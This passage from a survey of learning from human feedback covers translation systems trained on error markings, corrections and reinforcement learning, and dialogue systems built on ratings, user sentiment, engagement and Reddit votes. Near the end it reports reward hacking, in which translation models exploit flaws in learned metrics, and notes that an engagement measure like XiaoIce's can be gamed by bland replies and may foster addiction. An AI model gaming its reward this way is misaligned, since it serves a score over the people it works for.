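| None (starting system) | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| Human corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Human corrections, a fifth of the sentences | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Human markings | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| The system's own output for the corrected sentences | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| The system's own output for the marked sentences | 24.1 | 57.8 |

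The annotators spent about as much time on a fifth of the corrections as on all of the markings, so the markings helped more per hour. The markings also beat random markings and plain copying by half a point, which shows that the annotators had supplied useful information. By contrast, training on the corrections gave no better BLEU or TER than training the system on its own uncorrected translations of the same sentences. The corrections scored higher only on METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms (44.7 against 43.9). Training on reference translations for the same sentences gave 25.2 BLEU.

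This time, three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each trained system with the starting system's versions. They preferred the marking-trained system in 43% of cases and the starting system in 36%. For the correction-trained system, the figures were 49% and 35%. Both margins are modest, especially for markings, but they favor the trained systems, as the automatic scores did.

The group also tried to replace the annotators with learned models, as it had with the reward model. A model trained to mark errors labeled about 87% of words correctly but was no use for training. People marked only about one word in eight, so a program that never marked anything would have been about as accurate. A model that learned to correct errors did much better. It started from BERT, a network that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text, and learned from the roughly 1,000 human corrections.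 Applying it to the finished translations raised BLEU to 26.4, the largest gain in the study.

More recent work has put human error markings in a large language model's prompt. In the pilot study *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a model asked to correct its own translations labeled them correct and left them unchanged. With the errors marked, it made twice as many edits to the marked words, and human evaluators found nearly 70% of the edits correct.

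### A system that chooses its own feedback

If kinds of feedback differ this much in the human effort they require, a system could choose which to request. Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) built such a system in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, a year before the marking study appeared. A second network, the regulator, took each sentence and its translation as input and chose among a full correction, a marking of the correct parts, and self-training. In self-training, the system learns to reproduce its own earlier translation while some of its connections are randomly switched off, which requires no human feedback. One version of the regulator could also skip the sentence.

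The regulator also learned by policy gradient. Its reward was the improvement in BLEU on a validation set, divided by the cost of the feedback plus one. The cost was the number of characters typed for a correction, the number of words clicked for a marking, and zero for self-training. A correction that takes 59 keystrokes therefore has to improve BLEU sixty times as much as self-training does to earn the same reward. A program simulated all the feedback from reference translations. The table shows results on German-English TED talks. Each system stopped learning once its validation score had peaked.

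| Feedback | BLEU on test set | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 24.84 | |
| Corrections only | 25.60 | 417,000 |
| Markings only | 25.10 | 32,000 |
| Self-training only | 25.33 | 0 |
| Regulator with all three | 25.23 | 18,000 |

Kreutzer and Riezler emphasize that the regulator cut costs by a factor of up to 23 compared with full corrections, but self-training alone cost nothing and scored slightly higher on the test set. On the validation set, the regulator led self-training by 0.03 points. The regulator mostly chose self-training, and its choices seem to have depended little on the individual sentence. Its results closely matched those of a simple rule that picks the option with the best average reward three times out of four and another option at random otherwise.

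Mixing types of feedback did help somewhat on a second test with books, where the regulators had to choose without further training. The version limited to corrections and markings raised BLEU from 14.19 to 15.00, compared with 14.87 for corrections alone and 14.73 for self-training. The effort figures printed for that test can't be right, since they include a billion edits for 46,770 sentences, or more than 20,000 per sentence.

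Based on results like these, Kreutzer's thesis lists the "superiority of supervised learning" first among the limits of her approach. She suggests that a company may do better to use ratings to measure how good its system is, and then to select some of the rated translations for ordinary training.

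## Testing whether reinforcement learning improved translation at all

Most of the gains in the Heidelberg and Maryland experiments were in BLEU, and the systems had usually trained on BLEU or a similar metric. Google found in 2016 that readers may not notice such an improvement. In 2019, a group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argued that BLEU can rise during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the scores the system receives.

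### Google's human raters

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, built a neural system for Google's translation service. They trained it on reference translations until it stopped improving, then refined it with a policy gradient. The reward was GLEU, a score similar to BLEU but designed for single sentences. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output and the reference have in common, divides that count by the total number of such sequences in each text, and takes the lower result. The baseline was the average reward of 15 sampled translations of the same sentence.

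Reinforcement learning raised BLEU on English-French from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models, but lowered it slightly on English-German, from 24.67 to 24.60. Part of the French gain could also be had by tuning the system's search for the best translation. The search has two adjustable settings, one that stops it from favouring short sentences and one that penalizes leaving part of the source untranslated. On the French development set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 with both settings switched off, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with both tuned, which is about half the gain.

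Wu and colleagues then asked people fluent in both languages to rate four French translations of each of 500 sentences side by side, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The neural translations came from ensembles of eight models that pooled their predictions.

| Translation | BLEU | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
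| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people value. In the table, the neural system beat the phrase-based one by 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 points in human ratings. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would add roughly 0.14 points, which a test of this size could miss. Still, the measured change in ratings was slightly negative, and Google left reinforcement learning out of its tests on production data, where the neural system made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based one.

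Google's experiment rewarded overlap with a reference translation, so it provides little evidence about learning from human ratings. It shows that a BLEU gain of this size, typical of studies in this field, is weak evidence that the translations improved. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) added that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on stronger systems with newer designs.

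### Minimum risk training and the expected reward

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) at the Hebrew University asked what reinforcement learning was doing when it raised BLEU. They began with a proof about minimum risk training. In that method, a candidate can gain weight only at the expense of others in its small set of samples, whereas the expected reward depends on the model's probabilities for every possible output, including those outside the set.

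They built a toy model to show that the two can differ. It has three outputs and one adjustable number $\theta$, between 0 and 0.5.

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

In this example, the expected reward is highest at $\theta = 0.25$, but minimum risk training with two samples at a time settles at about 0.295. The expected reward there is 0.5605, only slightly below the maximum of 0.5625. The proof shows that minimum risk training isn't guaranteed to find the best model, but it doesn't show that the method does badly in practice.

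### Why sampling rarely finds a better word

The plain policy gradient does have such a guarantee, but Choshen and colleagues objected that it converges too slowly. A trained translation system concentrates its probability on a few words at each position, and a word is rewarded only when the system samples it. Suppose the best word has a probability of 0.001. If the system samples one translation per sentence and goes through the data 30 times, the chance that it samples that word in that position is about 3%.

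One test simulated the choice of a single word. The vocabulary had 30,715 word pieces, and the starting probabilities came from a real translation system. The best word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. The learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value, because smaller rates produced no improvement.

Even so, the best word reached first place within 100,000 updates only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, roughly the number they estimated for a real training run. In their real translation system, when the top choice was wrong, the word in the reference translation was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

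As Choshen and colleagues acknowledged, the simulation is too pessimistic in one respect. It learned each word choice separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for every sentence. If the network learns from one sentence that "Zug" can mean "draught", that translation also becomes more likely in similar sentences.

### A reward without information

Choshen and colleagues also noticed that training made the most likely words even more likely, whatever the reward, which they called the peakiness effect. Suppose that after "The train is", a system gives "late" a probability of 0.8 and "delayed" 0.2, and that every translation earns a reward of 1, with no baseline. Drawing "late" raises the raw score of "late" by 0.2 of a step, and drawing "delayed" lowers it by 0.8. These changes balance on average, because "late" is drawn four times as often. But training visits each position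 only a few times, and a little over half the time the first three draws would all be "late". The more likely word therefore usually gains, even though both words earn the same reward.

In one experiment, a German-English system's BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 after further training with a policy gradient and a reward based on BLEU. With a constant reward of 1 for every translation, it rose to 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84. Subtracting a constant so that the average reward was zero, which normally speeds up learning, stopped the system from learning.

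Like the randomly reassigned stars in the eBay study, the constant reward tested whether the system could improve without informative feedback. The system improved by 0.4 BLEU, a similarly awkward result. Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning probably helps only where the pretrained system is already "nearly" correct.

### The reply from Heidelberg

If that were true in general, user ratings could teach a translation system very little. Samuel Kiegeland of Heidelberg University and Julia Kreutzer, by then at Google, tested it in more settings in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They used two German-English systems. One had trained on TED talks with reference translations, then learned from scores on the same talks. The other had trained on 3.9 million sentences of other text, so the talks were new to it. They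 simulated the scores with BLEU and ran each method three times. The table shows BLEU on TED talks.

| Training | Familiar talks | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, more varied samples | 34.15 | 21.58 |
| Policy gradient, less varied samples | 34.26 | 23.82 |
| Policy gradient, rewards rescaled around zero | 34.30 | 23.50 |
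| Policy gradient, average reward subtracted | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| References | | 29.38 |

They confirmed part of the earlier findings. Every method made the most likely words even more likely, and gains on familiar talks were about half a BLEU point at best. But they could not reproduce the success of the constant reward. It gained only 0.01 on familiar talks. In the new domain, it lowered BLEU at the usual learning rate, and the 20.35 in the table is the starting system's score. With a tenth of that learning rate, it gained 0.09.

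The constant reward also gave the best evidence that peakiness was not the whole explanation. In the new domain, it raised the average probability of the most likely word by 115%, more than any other method in the table, but the translations did not improve. Training the system on its own translations of the talks didn't help either, so seeing the new source sentences was not enough.

Training worked much better when it could lower a translation's probability, which requires a baseline or rescaled rewards. Subtracting the average reward raised the gain in the new domain from 2.27 to 4.18 points, 46% of the gain from training on reference translations. Minimum risk training achieved 75% of the gain from references, but it needs five scores per sentence.

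The results on sampling are less clear-cut. Kiegeland and Kreutzer stress exploration, and found that more varied sampling moved more of the reference's words out of the lowest ranks, but Choshen and colleagues had already pointed out that such words stay too improbable to appear in a translation. Less varied sampling worked better in the new domain. It also concentrated the probabilities more, and this peakiness may explain some of the gain.

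Reinforcement learning works better in the new domain because the system still has something to learn there. Choshen and colleagues drew their training sentences from the collection the system had already trained on with references, and scores for those sentences added little. Results with and without beam search support this explanation. Translation systems often use beam search, which keeps several partial translations instead of committing to the most likely word at each step. On familiar talks, subtracting the average reward gained 0.71 points without beam search but only 0.28 with it, much as Google's gain shrank when the search was tuned. In the new domain the gains were 4.57 and 4.18, so a better search could not have replaced the training.

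The two studies give reason to doubt small gains on familiar text unless the researchers also tested a constant or random reward. They also show that an informative reward can improve a system that is far from correct, which contradicts the broadest claim of Choshen and colleagues. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer computed their scores using BLEU and hidden references, so the scores lacked the inconsistency of human ratings. Neither study included human judgments of whether the translations were better.

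### Simple policy gradients for large language models

Three years later, Kreutzer was among the researchers who argued that the old algorithm suits language models very well. The usual recipe for training assistants uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that also limits the size of each update and uses a critic, as the Maryland group did. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, removed these parts one by one. Removing the limit did no harm, since it had applied less than 5% of the time. Relying on the critic to reduce noise made the results worse, because its predictions are biased.

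They then treated the whole output as one choice with one reward, as the Heidelberg and Maryland groups had in 2017. Their preferred method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples $k$ outputs for each input and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(r(y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r(y_j)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

If two translations of a sentence score 0.8 and 0.4, each score is the baseline for the other, so the update weights are +0.4 and −0.4. Unlike a running average, this baseline adjusts to how hard each sentence is. Scoring more than one translation per sentence is practical because a reward model supplies the scores.

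The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference answer on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues and on dialogues collected by Anthropic. Pythia and Llama are pretrained language models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Policy gradient, running average subtracted | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
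| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The comparison probably makes the simple methods look better than they are on dialogue. PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for the policy gradient with a running average, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. The 3-point difference on summaries is a more reliable guide to how well the running-average method works. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

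Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation relies on the same concentration of probability that worried Choshen and colleagues. After the first token, the Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues used put about 60% of its probability on a single token at each step, and over 90% on the top 16 of 32,000. They saw this as helpful because it keeps the updates from varying wildly. Both views can be right, because a model with concentrated probabilities can easily learn to choose among its likely outputs even though it is hard to find good outputs that have low probability. A large pretrained model that has also been trained on demonstrations usually gives good outputs a high probability, so it is closer to the "nearly correct" system for which Choshen and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to work.

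### Learned metrics as rewards, 2025 and 2026

Recent work on translation combines such language models with better rewards. COMET is a neural network trained on human judgments to score a translation, given the source sentence and a reference translation. COMETKiwi does the same without the reference, and MetricX is another learned metric. In effect, each is a reward model already trained on human ratings, with far more data than the 800 translations the Heidelberg students judged.

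*R1-T1* (2025) used COMET as the reward for a model that reasons in writing before it translates, and trained it with a modified version of REINFORCE++, a newer relative of the 1992 REINFORCE algorithm. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) used a word-overlap score such as BLEU, a COMET-type score, or the sum of both. *SSR-Zero* used no outside metric and had the model judge its own translations. Trained on 13,000 untranslated texts, its 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a general 32-billion-parameter model on English-Chinese benchmarks.

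A system trained on a learned metric can exploit the metric's flaws instead of achieving the real goal, which is how *RIVAL* (2025) describes reward hacking. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects translations that MetricX misjudges and reports that such flaws lead to reward hacking in training. According to *DeepTrans* (2025), COMET also evaluates literary text poorly.

Researchers have responded by adjusting the reward. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) takes half of its reward from COMETKiwi and half from LaBSE, which compares the meaning of the source and the translation, to catch fluent translations with a different meaning. *PEGRL* (2026) gives a reward of −1 to any output that repeats itself excessively or runs on without end.

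Many of these studies also measure success with automatic metrics. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), for example, used four and gave COMET the most weight. If a system trains on one learned metric and does well on a similar one, both may share the same blind spots, so the higher score may not mean better translations, as Google found in 2016 with a weaker metric.

Automatic metrics and human judges disagreed considerably about one entry in the 2025 WMT translation contest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), published before the human results were ready, warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues,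 2025) reported that human judges placed it considerably below the best systems. It was still the best entry in the category with restricted resources, so the metrics had overrated a strong system. The result doesn't show whether training on metrics, choosing among candidates or something else caused the gap.

Researchers at the AI company Cohere found that xCOMET, a newer member of the COMET family, and MetricX no longer agree well with human evaluation. In *North Small Translate* (2026), they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge accuracy and fluency instead.

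Human evaluators have confirmed the gains of at least one method that trains on a learned metric, Direct Quality Optimization (*Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*). It is a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a reinforcement learning step. WMT (2026) again planned to have people evaluate the systems in its 2026 contest.

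## Dialogue systems trained on success, satisfaction and engagement, 2016 to 2020

Translation output can be compared with a reference, but this works poorly for conversation, where one remark can have many good replies with no words in common. Developers of dialogue systems therefore looked for signals from people, such as whether a caller found what they wanted, whether a chat partner seemed pleased, how long the conversation lasted, or how many strangers upvoted a reply.

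Between 2016 and 2020, groups at Cambridge University, Facebook and Microsoft built dialogue systems around signals of success, satisfaction or engagement, but none of them used these signals to change a model that writes its own sentences. The Cambridge and Facebook systems learned directly from feedback to choose from a fixed list of actions or replies. Microsoft's DialogRPT only ranked replies that another model had written. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce included a model that writes replies, but that model learned by imitating conversations, and engineers used the engagement signal mostly to decide which components to keep.

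### A restaurant line that asks for ratings only when unsure

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a telephone system that helps callers find a restaurant in Cambridge. It covered about 150 restaurants. At each turn it chose one of 20 actions, such as asking what kind of food the caller wanted, and a template turned the action into a sentence. The reward was 20 points for a successful call and zero for a failed one, minus one point for every turn.

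It was hard to decide which calls had succeeded. Researchers usually paid people to call with a set task, then either checked whether the system had completed it or asked the caller. The two answers often differ. In the paper's example, a caller who is supposed to ask for a restaurant's phone number and address forgets the address but reports that the call was a success. An earlier Cambridge method trained only on calls where both answers agreed, so it needed about 700 calls to get 500 useful ones. That method also can't work in a real service, where callers' goals aren't known in advance.

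Su and colleagues instead trained a reward model on callers' ratings while the system was learning. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each of its predictions. After each call, the calculation has four steps:

1. A neural network compresses the record of the call into 64 numbers, written $d$. The network had learned to do this from 8,565 earlier calls, without ratings, by trying to reconstruct each call from its numbers.
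2. The Gaussian process compares the call with every call that already has a rating. The similarity of calls $d$ and $d'$ is $p^2 \exp(-\lVert d-d'\rVert^2 / 2l^2)$, where $p$ and $l$ are fitted to the data. It shrinks towards zero as the calls become less alike.
3. From the similar calls and their ratings, it estimates a hidden score $\mu$ for the new call and a variance $\sigma^2$. The variance is small if many similar calls have ratings, and large if few do.
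4. It combines the two into a probability that the caller would rate the call a success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, large positive numbers into almost 100% and large negative numbers into almost 0%. A large variance pulls the probability towards 50%. The system asked the caller for a rating only if the probability was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise used its prediction as the reward. The table shows the calculation with invented values.

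| The new call resembles | $\mu$ | $\sigma^2$ | Chance of success | Ask for a rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many calls rated as successes | 1.5 | 0.25 | 91% | no |
| A few calls rated as successes | 1.5 | 3 | 77% | yes |
| No rated call | 0 | 4 | 50% | yes |
| Many calls rated as failures | −1.5 | 0.25 | 9% | no |

The model also has a noise term, so one careless rating doesn't outweigh the ratings of many similar calls.

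At first the system asked for a rating after every call, and over the first 50 calls it narrowed the range in which it asked to 15–85%. In three training runs of 850 calls each, it asked for 454 ratings, or about 150 per run, 82% fewer than if it had asked every time. The next table gives the share of calls that callers rated as successful, by the source of the system's reward.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400 to 500 | Calls 500 to 850 |
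|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, if it matched the task check | 85.0% | |
| Network trained on 1,000 simulated calls | 89.0% | |
| Caller's rating after every call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The last three rows don't differ significantly between calls 400 and 500. After call 500, the Gaussian process did significantly better than a system that treated every rating as accurate. Su and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian process's noise term, since callers often rated carelessly.

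The reward model was better at recognizing successes than failures. Among the 2,096 calls that didn't need a rating, its prediction matched the caller's opinion about 95% of the time, but always predicting success would have matched 90%. It identified only 52% of the 204 calls that callers considered failures, so about 100 of them received the full 20 points.

The method also reduced the number of ratings needed, but not the number of calls. Unlike the language model in the assistant recipe, a phone system needs people to practise with, so each of the 850 training calls still took up a caller's time. Su and colleagues accepted that people are better at comparing than at giving absolute scores, but considered ranking pairs of calls too costly.

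### Learning from the other person's words

Asking users to rate replies interrupts the conversation, and a user's next remark often already shows whether the last reply was good. Two Facebook studies tried to train dialogue systems on those remarks.

In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues had a model answer questions about films by choosing from a list of candidates. A person acting as teacher responded in ordinary words. For instance, when the model gave an actor's name as a film's genre, the teacher pointed out that the question had asked for a genre.

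The main method, forward prediction, trains the model to predict what the teacher will say. The model gives each candidate answer $a$ a probability $p_a$ and represents it as a list of numbers $y_a$. If it answered $\hat a$, it predicts the teacher's response from its reading of the question together with

$$o = \sum_a p_a\, y_a + p_{\hat a}\,\beta$$

where $\beta$ is a learned list of numbers that marks the answer given. Suppose someone asks who acted in *Licence to Kill*, the model answers "Billy Madison", and the teacher replies that the answer is Timothy Dalton. That reply is easier to predict if the sum already leans towards Timothy Dalton, so training should make him more probable. If the teacher says "Correct!", the reply is easier to predict when the model gave its own answer a high probability, because that makes the last term large. The model can thus become better at answering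 without ever receiving a score.

The researchers first trained a model on 1,000 questions with correct answers. They then had crowdworkers respond to its answers to another 10,000 questions and tested it on about 8,000 more. They compared forward prediction with plain imitation, in which the model trains on whichever of its own answers were marked correct using an answer key rather than by people.

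| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with answers | 33.3% |
| Plus imitation of its correct answers | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction alone | 35.8% |
| Forward prediction and imitation, no marks on the new answers | 43.1% |
| Forward prediction and imitation, all new answers marked | 44.1% |
| 5,000 questions with answers | 42.9% |
| 10,000 questions with answers | 47.6% |

Without marks, imitation could only use the first 1,000 questions, so the rise from 33.3% to 43.1% came from the teachers' words. Feedback on 10,000 answers helped about as much as 4,000 extra questions with correct answers. The paper says that forward prediction alone comes close to full supervision, but it reached only 35.8%, far below the 47.6% from full supervision.

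The crowdworkers' instructions included the correct answer to each question, and many of them passed it on to the model. A test with scripted feedback suggests that this helped. The combined method without marks reached 38.2% when the feedback only indicated whether the model was right, and 47.3% when it also included the right answer. People who ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer can't include it in their feedback.

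Forward prediction could also collapse when the model did well. In a simulation with very simple stories, the model answered almost everything correctly by the third round, so nearly all the feedback was positive. It then learned to predict the same feedback regardless of the question. Accuracy fell from 100% to 30%, recovered to 100%, and then fell to 29%. Training equally on each type of feedback prevented this, as did giving random answers half the time.

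### A chatbot that asks for corrections

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to small talk. Its "self-feeding" chatbot picked each reply from 127,712 things people had said in earlier conversations. A classifier estimated from the user's latest message whether the user was satisfied, with a message like "What are you talking about?" suggesting they were not. An MIT group similarly treated users' sentiment as a reward that year.

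If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot stored the user's message as an example of a good reply to the conversation so far. This works because both sides of a casual chat have the same role, whereas a customer service bot doesn't need to learn to talk like a customer. If the user seemed dissatisfied, the chatbot apologized and asked what it should have said. In one conversation, a user asked the chatbot about the last mistake it had made, and it replied that it had a toothpick business. When the user objected, the chatbot asked for a better reply, and the user wrote "told me about a recent mistake".

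In a sample of 200 corrections, only 53% could be used as chatbot replies without editing. The others were instructions, lists of options or suggestions with the reply somewhere inside. The researchers therefore didn't add the corrections to the chatbot's stock of good replies. They trained the model to predict corrections as a separate task, marked with a special token, and used the same parameters for this task and for dialogue.

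The classifier learned from 1,000 messages whose writers had rated the chatbot's previous reply, and it reached an F1 score of 0.84 at spotting dissatisfied users. A method that asked for help whenever the chatbot was unsure of its own reply scored at most 0.56, and did so by flagging nearly every message. The Cambridge system had successfully relied on a different kind of uncertainty, about whether a caller was satisfied. In small talk, a chatbot can be unsure of its reply because several replies would be fine.

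Hancock and colleagues tested how often the model picked the real human reply from 20 options, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. In the table, an "exchange" is a message from a conversation between two people, together with the reply that followed.

| Training data | 20,000 exchanges | 131,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
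| Plus 60,000 corrections | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 46.3% |
| Plus 32,000 of the chatbot's own replies that seemed to satisfy users | 22.7% | 40.4% |

With 20,000 human exchanges as initial training data, adding the feedback helped about as much as adding 40,000 more human exchanges, which gave 39.1%. With 131,000, the feedback added only 1.6 points. Corrections helped more than messages from satisfied users, probably because each one addressed a mistake the model had made.

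The last row shows a risk of training a chatbot on its own successful replies. At eBay, learning to copy machine output helped because the output came from a better system. Here it came from the chatbot itself, and the satisfaction filter wasn't precise enough to remove the bad replies. Good replies are hard to detect because they usually lead to a normal next message, while bad replies provoke a few typical complaints.

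The "deployed" chatbot in this study talked only to crowdworkers, whom the researchers told to chat as they would with someone they had just met. It collected its first 40,000 corrections in 17,250 conversations of ten turns, so it interrupted each conversation more than twice on average to ask for help. People chatting for fun might not tolerate this as the paid workers did. The study also tested the chatbot indirectly, by whether it picked the right reply from a list, and doesn't report whether people enjoyed talking to the improved version more.

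### XiaoIce and conversation turns per session

The Cambridge system lost a point for every turn, whereas Microsoft wanted its chatbot XiaoIce to have longer conversations. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion with the personality of an 18-year-old girl, and 660 million users had subscribed by July 2018. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, contrasted such "social chatbots" with assistants like Siri, which should complete a task and end the conversation as quickly as possible. They proposed measuring a social chatbot by the average number of conversation turns per session.

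Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, write that they optimized XiaoIce for turns per session. They describe the chatbot as a reinforcement learning problem with that number as the reward, but the system they built has no algorithm that maximizes it. Hand-written rules and separately trained classifiers decide what kind of response to give. Engineers changed one component at a time and ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. They list optimizing the components jointly with reinforcement learning as future work.

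| Component | What it learned from | Effect on turns per session |
|---|---|---|
| Topic manager, which changes the subject when a chat stalls | 50,000 sessions labelled by hand | +0.5 in general chat |
| Neural reply generator and a search of quotations and lectures | Human and XiaoIce conversations (generator) | +0.5 in general chat |
| Comments on users' pictures | How often users followed up on a comment | Doubled in conversations with pictures |
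| Detection of users' emotions and opinions | 10,000 sessions labelled by hand | No significant change |

Only XiaoIce's picture comments learned directly from users' behaviour on a large scale, using 28 million pictures with six comments each. Its other replies came from a ranker that scored candidates from the neural generator and from databases of earlier conversations and quotations. The ranker learned about engagement from labellers' guesses rather than from what users did. The labellers marked 50,000 dialogues by hand, giving a reply 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it was likely to keep it going, and 2 if it was likely to drive it forward.

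XiaoIce's engineers looked at user numbers as well as turns per session. They kept the emotion component because the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months when they tested it. They judged most of XiaoIce's 230 special skills, such as telling the weather or counting sheep, by how many people used them, since a single skill was unlikely to change the average conversation.

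XiaoIce's turns per session rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the fourth, in 2016, and stayed there through 2018. A Microsoft user study found an average of 9 for conversations between people. Microsoft's researchers count XiaoIce's longer conversations as a success, but people may end a conversation because they have said what they wanted to. The versions also differed in many ways, including the countries and apps where XiaoIce was available, so the rise can't be credited to any one improvement.

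The measure leaves out whether a reply was true or useful, and whether the conversation did the user any good. It can also be gamed. Zhou and colleagues note that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation but put people off in the long run. They therefore averaged over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users. The user count is necessary because the average rises when people who chat only briefly leave.

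Very long conversations also raise the average, and they aren't obviously good. The longest text conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. Zhou and colleagues warn that users might become addicted to a companion with a "perfect" personality. XiaoIce limited sessions to 30 minutes to make users take breaks, and could suggest going to bed to a user who started a long conversation at 2 a.m. Both measures tend to lower the average that the company was trying to raise. The same conflict arises with engagement signals in today's assistants.

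### Ranking replies by Reddit votes

XiaoIce's designers could measure engagement because they had millions of users. Another Microsoft group, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), measured it from public data in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They trained DialogRPT on Reddit, a discussion site where people reply to comments and vote them up or down, using three signals for each comment: the number of direct replies, the length of the longest chain of replies below it, and upvotes minus downvotes.

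Raw counts are a poor measure of quality because a dull comment in a popular forum can get more votes than a clever one in a quiet forum, and early comments get more than late ones. Gao and colleagues therefore compared only pairs of replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, in which one beat the other by a minimum margin. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes could not be the winner. DialogRPT learned to score comments from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the Heidelberg group had used for pairs of translations. The earlier comment in a pair still has a head start of up to an hour, but the model's only input is the text, so this mostly adds noise to the labels.

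The researchers trained the model on pairs from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 5,000 pairs per signal from 2013. The paper describes its training set as 133 million pairs of human feedback data, but only about 88 million reflect votes or replies. The other 46 million or so pair a real comment with a random or machine-written one. The table shows how often each method picked the winner. Random guessing would be right half the time.

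| Signal | Training pairs | DialogRPT | Average score of the words | DialoGPT's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replies | 22.3 million | 75.2% | 59.6% | 51.3% |
| Longest chain | 25.1 million | 69.5% | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| Votes | 40.7 million | 68.3% | 57.1% | 48.8% |

The last column shows how often DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained to imitate 147 million Reddit conversations, gave the winning comment the higher probability. It did no better than chance, so imitating what people write had taught it almost nothing about which comments other people respond to.

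Replies that do well on a forum don't always suit a chatbot, which talks to one person. After "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the model predicted many direct replies to "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" and many votes for a link to a free textbook, though both responses address a crowd.

Gao and colleagues checked the scores against people's preferences by showing each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies to five judges. The three Reddit scores, combined with the best weights, agreed with the judges 62.9% of the time. These weights were positive for votes and long chains but negative for direct replies, which suggests that the judges disliked remarks aimed at a crowd. Multiplying the combined score by the output of another model, trained to tell real replies from random and machine-written ones, raised agreement to 79.2%. The paper gives no result for this model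 alone, so it's unclear how much of the 79.2% came from Reddit's votes.

DialogRPT left DialoGPT unchanged and only chose among its replies. Gao and colleagues suggested using the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning in future work, but one of their results shows why that would have been risky. A model trained to tell real replies from random ones scored the real reply above DialoGPT's only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding 5.3 million pairs with machine-written replies to the training data raised this to 88%. A ranker can be badly wrong about kinds of text missing from its training data, and a generator trained to raise the ranker's score would keep producing new kinds of text.

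## Training a chatbot on users' sentiment at MIT, 2019 and 2020

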